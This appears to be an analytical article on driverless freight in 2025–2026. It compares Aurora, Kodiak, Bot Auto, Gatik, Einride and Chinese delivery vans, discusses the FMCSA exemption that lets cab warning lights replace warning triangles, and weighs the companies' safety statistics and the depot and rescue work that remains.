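Aurora got around this by using another manufacturer's truck. FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso* reported that in October 2025 the company planned a fleet of International LT trucks that would run without the observer. Aurora launched its International trucks in July 2026, with cheaper hardware designed to last a million miles (Lockridge, 2026, *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*). On 28 October its chief executive, Chris Urmson, said the system was hauling freight for major carriers with nobody behind the wheel. His statement doesn't show how many of the older trucks still carry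 an observer.

Aurora has added routes quickly. By February 2026 it had expanded to El Paso, Laredo and Phoenix, and its network linked five pairs of cities, which it counts as ten routes. The longest, about 1,000 miles (1,600 km) between Fort Worth and Phoenix, takes roughly 15 hours. American truck drivers may drive for at most 11 hours before a 10-hour rest, and they need a half-hour break after eight, as Jacobs explains in *Driverless freight hits a new milestone with Aurora's 1,000-mile route*. A lone driver would need at least 25.5 hours for the trip. The automated truck cuts that by about 40%, a little less than the "nearly in half" that Aurora advertises. Two drivers taking turns can already save most of the same time.

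The size of Aurora's fleet is less certain. Jacobs counted 30 trucks early in 2026, ten of them fully driverless. In April Aurora told the regulator that it had 109 heavy trucks, and some reports treated all of them as driverless. Aurora expects to have 200 driverless trucks in operation by the end of 2026, according to Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production*. In late October more than 20 new trucks were about to join the fleet, and Aurora hoped to build 20 a week from early December. That rate would add about 80 more by New Year, so Aurora can reach 200 only if around 100 others are already running. Quality checks and late parts slowed assembly in the autumn, according to finanzen.at's *Aurora* (2026), so the target looks doubtful.

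Aurora's *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reports more than 250,000 driverless miles by January 2026, and the company describes its safety record as perfect. American trucks have between one and two fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so an average human driver would almost certainly have none in 250,000 miles either. By the rule of three, showing that driverless trucks have fewer than 1.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles would take 200 million miles without a fatal crash. A fleet of 200 trucks, each driving 150,000 miles a year, would need almost seven years to cover that distance.

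### Kodiak and Bot Auto

The Californian company Kodiak has run trucks with nobody in the cab since December 2024. They carry sand for oil wells in the Permian Basin of west Texas, mostly on private roads, so the work is more like hauling in a mine than highway freight. According to Kodiak AI (2026), customers owned 35 of these trucks at the end of June 2026, and the trucks had completed more than 40,000 hours of paid driverless work.

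Kodiak still uses safety drivers on highways. *Kodiak AI and Charger USA launch autonomous trucking between Dallas and Laredo* describes a 435-mile (700 km) route that opened in September with a safety driver at the wheel. Kodiak has also delivered more than 1,300 loads for IKEA with someone on board. It plans to begin driverless long-distance runs by the end of 2026, once it completes its safety case, the structured argument that the truck is safe enough for those roads. It says 96% of the claims and evidence were materially complete in September, up from 91% in July. This percentage measures progress on the safety case, not how safe the truck is, and the unfinished 4% could include the claims that are hardest to prove.

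California opened its roads to tests of heavy automated trucks only in April 2026. Kodiak received a permit in August but has to start with a safety driver (Kodiak AI, 2026).

Bot Auto completed its first paid highway run with nobody on board on 29 April 2026. Truck News' *Bot Auto completes humanless commercial truckload delivery* reported that the truck left Houston shortly after 1 a.m. and drove 231 miles (372 km) to Hutchins, near Dallas, in about four hours. The company had 12 tractors and two commercial routes at the time. Bot Auto's *Houston, We Don't Have a Problem* (2026) names a truck park at each end of the trip, so the truck avoided the hardest city streets, though it still handled traffic lights and side streets. One successful run shows the trip is possible but gives almost no information about how often such trips would fail.

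Bot Auto stressed that no remote operator took part, but in August it announced that it would use remote assistants based in the United States (Guthrie, 2026, *Bot Auto to use U.S.-based remote assistants for its autonomous trucking operations*). The two statements are consistent if the assistants only advise a truck that is already safe.

### Nobody to put out the triangles

An old roadside rule became one of the biggest legal obstacles to running trucks with nobody on board in the United States. When a commercial truck stops on a highway or its shoulder, the driver has ten minutes to put out three warning devices, usually reflective triangles: one about 10 feet (3 metres) from the truck, one 100 feet (30 metres) behind it and one 100 feet ahead. Aurora's observer could have placed them, but a truck with nobody on board has no one to do it.

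In 2023 Aurora and Waymo asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking companies, to let them use flashing amber lights on the cab instead. The agency refused in December 2024, saying the request lacked adequate monitoring. Aurora sued, then dropped the case after FMCSA gave it a temporary waiver in October 2025. On 7 October 2026 the agency granted a five-year exemption, as Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* reported. Any company with Level 4 trucks can use it after notifying FMCSA and meeting the conditions.

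The lights must come on within five minutes of a stop and have a backup power supply. Companies have five days to report any crash that happens while the lights are on or should have been on, according to *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles (2026)*.

The first waiver has produced little evidence so far. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026) gives Aurora's figures for three months, when 34 trucks drove more than 500,000 miles, their warning lights flashed for nearly ten hours in total, and nobody hit a stopped truck. By the rule of three, ten hours without a crash is still compatible with a true rate of about one crash every three hours.

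Studies of other drivers' behaviour are more informative. Drivers began to brake or change lanes farther from the truck when they saw the lights than when they saw triangles, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos autorizó a los camiones sin conductor a prescindir de los* (2026). Aurora supported its request with a study sponsored by Waymo and one of its own, so independent researchers should repeat the work. But the finding is plausible, because a car at 65 mph covers 100 feet in about one second, so on a straight road a triangle adds little to the warning from a bright light high on the cab.

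The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers, has a stronger case about curves and hills. On those stretches, the rule lets a driver put a triangle up to 500 feet (150 metres) back, where approaching drivers see it about five seconds before they reach the truck. A light on the cab may stay out of sight until the truck appears. FMCSA replied to such objections that triangles also fall over, and that drivers sometimes misplace them or are too badly hurt to put them out. Those problems don't make a cab light visible around a bend, but the company could program its trucks to avoid stopping near bends and crests when possible.

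A cargo van driver, Kostas Giannoulias, challenged the earlier waivers in court. On 5 October the judges refused to suspend the waivers, and Giannoulias asked them to reconsider the same day, citing internal material from an Aurora employee. The exemption took effect on 7 October.

### Short runs between warehouses and shops

Gatik, another Californian company, delivers for large retailers with box trucks 26 to 30 feet (8 to 9 metres) long. In mid-2025 it began running some of them with nobody on board. It had ten of these driverless trucks around Dallas, Phoenix and northwest Arkansas in January 2026, according to FreightWaves' *Gatik launches fully driverless commercial trucking operations*. They had completed 60,000 orders and driven for more than 2,000 hours and 10,000 miles on public roads.

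These figures work out to only about a sixth of a mile (270 metres) of public road per order, at an average speed of only about 5 mph. Probably one trip carried many orders, or much of the driving took place in yards and on private land. The number of orders is therefore a poor guide to how much experience the trucks have in traffic.

Growth also seems to have slowed. Gatik had completed 85,000 driverless orders by late August, according to *Gatik raises $200M to scale driverless freight to thousands* (Wasson, 2026). It completed 60,000 of these in the first seven months and only 25,000 in the next seven or so, although in January it had planned to have 60 driverless trucks within weeks. The company may now count orders differently, or its expansion may have taken longer than planned.

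FreightWaves' *PepsiCo and Gatik launch commercial driverless trucking deployment* reported in June that Gatik's trucks serve about 250 shops for PepsiCo. The trucks visit the same places repeatedly, so engineers can study each entrance and loading dock in advance. A box truck has no trailer to unhook and can back straight into a dock. Remote supervisors, each responsible for several trucks, decide whether a truck should go but don't drive it on public roads.

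Gatik's "short" routes extend up to 400 miles (640 km) and include highways at 65 mph. On those routes, Gatik faces many of the same problems as Aurora, but with lighter trucks. At the same speed, a 12-tonne truck has a third of the kinetic energy of a 36-tonne one.

In September 2026 the supermarket chain Lidl and the Swedish company Einride began using an electric truck with no driver's cab to supply a shop in Germany (Salisbury, 2026, *Lidl and Einride put Germany’s first cab-less electric truck on public roads*). If the truck runs under a German test permit, somebody still has to stay close enough to override it.

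### Small delivery vehicles

China has by far the largest fleets of driverless goods vehicles on ordinary roads. Neolix, in Beijing, had put more than 10,000 small electric vans into service by late 2025, and its rival Zelos, in Suzhou, was supplying thousands a year. Both fleets are probably much larger now. The vans carry up to about a tonne, have no cab and usually travel at about 40 km/h or less. City authorities decide which streets they may use, and people monitor them from control rooms.

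A two-tonne van at 40 km/h has less than a hundredth of the kinetic energy of the highway truck. It can stop almost anywhere without putting drivers behind it in much danger, and it can drive slowly when its software is unsure. It can still kill a pedestrian or a cyclist, so it needs to detect people as reliably as a robotaxi does at the same speed.

Most of these vans carry parcels from a sorting centre to a neighbourhood depot, where staff unload them. This avoids a problem that made Nuro's business harder, because its vehicles had no courier to carry orders up the stairs to a customer's door. Nuro had permission to build thousands of its delivery vehicles but never did, and it now develops driving systems for other companies' vehicles. The Chinese companies' vans are also cheap. In 2025 Zelos launched one for less than 20,000 yuan (about $2,800), plus a monthly fee for the driving software,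 so a parcel company can recover the cost quickly even if the van is slow.

Smaller robots avoid the road almost entirely. The company Starship had more than 2,000 of them delivering food and groceries by late 2025, mostly on pavements at walking pace. They carry little kinetic energy but can still cause trouble. In Pittsburgh in 2019, a student who uses a wheelchair said that a waiting robot had blocked the kerb ramp and left her stuck in the road as the traffic lights changed.

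### The work that remains

Automated freight still needs people at both ends of the trip. Somebody has to load the goods and secure them so they don't shift when the truck brakes. If the truck is a tractor with a trailer, somebody also has to connect the air and electric lines and check the coupling. A trained inspector examines the brakes, tyres and lights before departure, because no driver will notice a fault on the way. A diesel truck can carry enough fuel for 1,000 miles, so staff can refuel it at the depot.

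Much of this work is already done today, but drivers do part of it and nobody counts that part as a separate job. A trucking company that removes the driver has to hire or train people to do it at every depot, which is easier with a few busy routes than with many quiet ones.

Roadside rescue depends most on distance. For a crew to reach any breakdown between Fort Worth and Phoenix within an hour at 60 mph, Aurora would need a base every 120 miles, or about nine along the route, each staffed day and night. Revenue from ten trucks could never cover that cost, but revenue from several thousand might. A single base can cover Gatik's deliveries around Dallas, and a parcel company can send somebody from the nearest depot to free a stuck van. Rescuers also have to walk on the highway shoulder, so the exemption from putting out warning triangles removes only part of the danger to people there.

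### The three kinds compared

| Company | Where it runs | Who is on board | Published scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Highways between Texas and Phoenix | Nobody planned in the newest trucks; an observer in many older ones early in 2026 | Over 250,000 driverless miles by January 2026 |
| Bot Auto | Houston to Dallas | Nobody on the April 2026 run | 12 tractors, not all driverless |
| Kodiak, highways | Dallas to Laredo and other routes | Safety driver | Driverless start planned by the end of 2026 |
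| Kodiak, oilfield | West Texas, mostly private roads | Nobody | 35 trucks, over 40,000 hours by June 2026 |
| Gatik | Warehouses to shops in three states | Nobody | 10 trucks in January 2026; 85,000 orders by August |
| Einride and Lidl | Warehouse to a German supermarket | Nobody; the truck has no cab | One truck announced |
| Neolix | City streets, mainly in China | Nobody | More than 10,000 vans by late 2025 |
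| Zelos | City streets, mainly in China | Nobody | Thousands of vans a year in 2025 |

Small delivery vehicles are clearly easier to automate than buses or robotaxis. They travel slowly and their cargo can tolerate delays, and the Chinese fleets are already several times the size of Waymo's. The comparison slightly overstates their advantage, because passengers wouldn't accept a ride that stopped whenever the software was uncertain.

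Short runs between warehouses and shops are probably easier to automate than city bus routes. The route can be just as predictable, there are no standing passengers, and the company can change the delivery time or stop serving a difficult shop. The comparison with robotaxis is less certain. Gatik can prepare for every stop, while Waymo has to handle any address in its service area. However, Waymo has driven thousands of times as far on public roads as Gatik had by January.

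The claim that freight is easier to automate is weakest for long-distance trucks. Highway driving is usually simpler than city driving, but mistakes at highway speed are more dangerous, and a truck may break down far from help. Roadworks are a particular concern because Waymo's cars kept driving into them on California's freeways even after a software fix. A truck that made the same mistake would need about 50% more distance to stop than a car and would hit the work zone with far more energy.

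A long-distance coach would be harder still, because it would have most of the truck's problems and 50 passengers as well.
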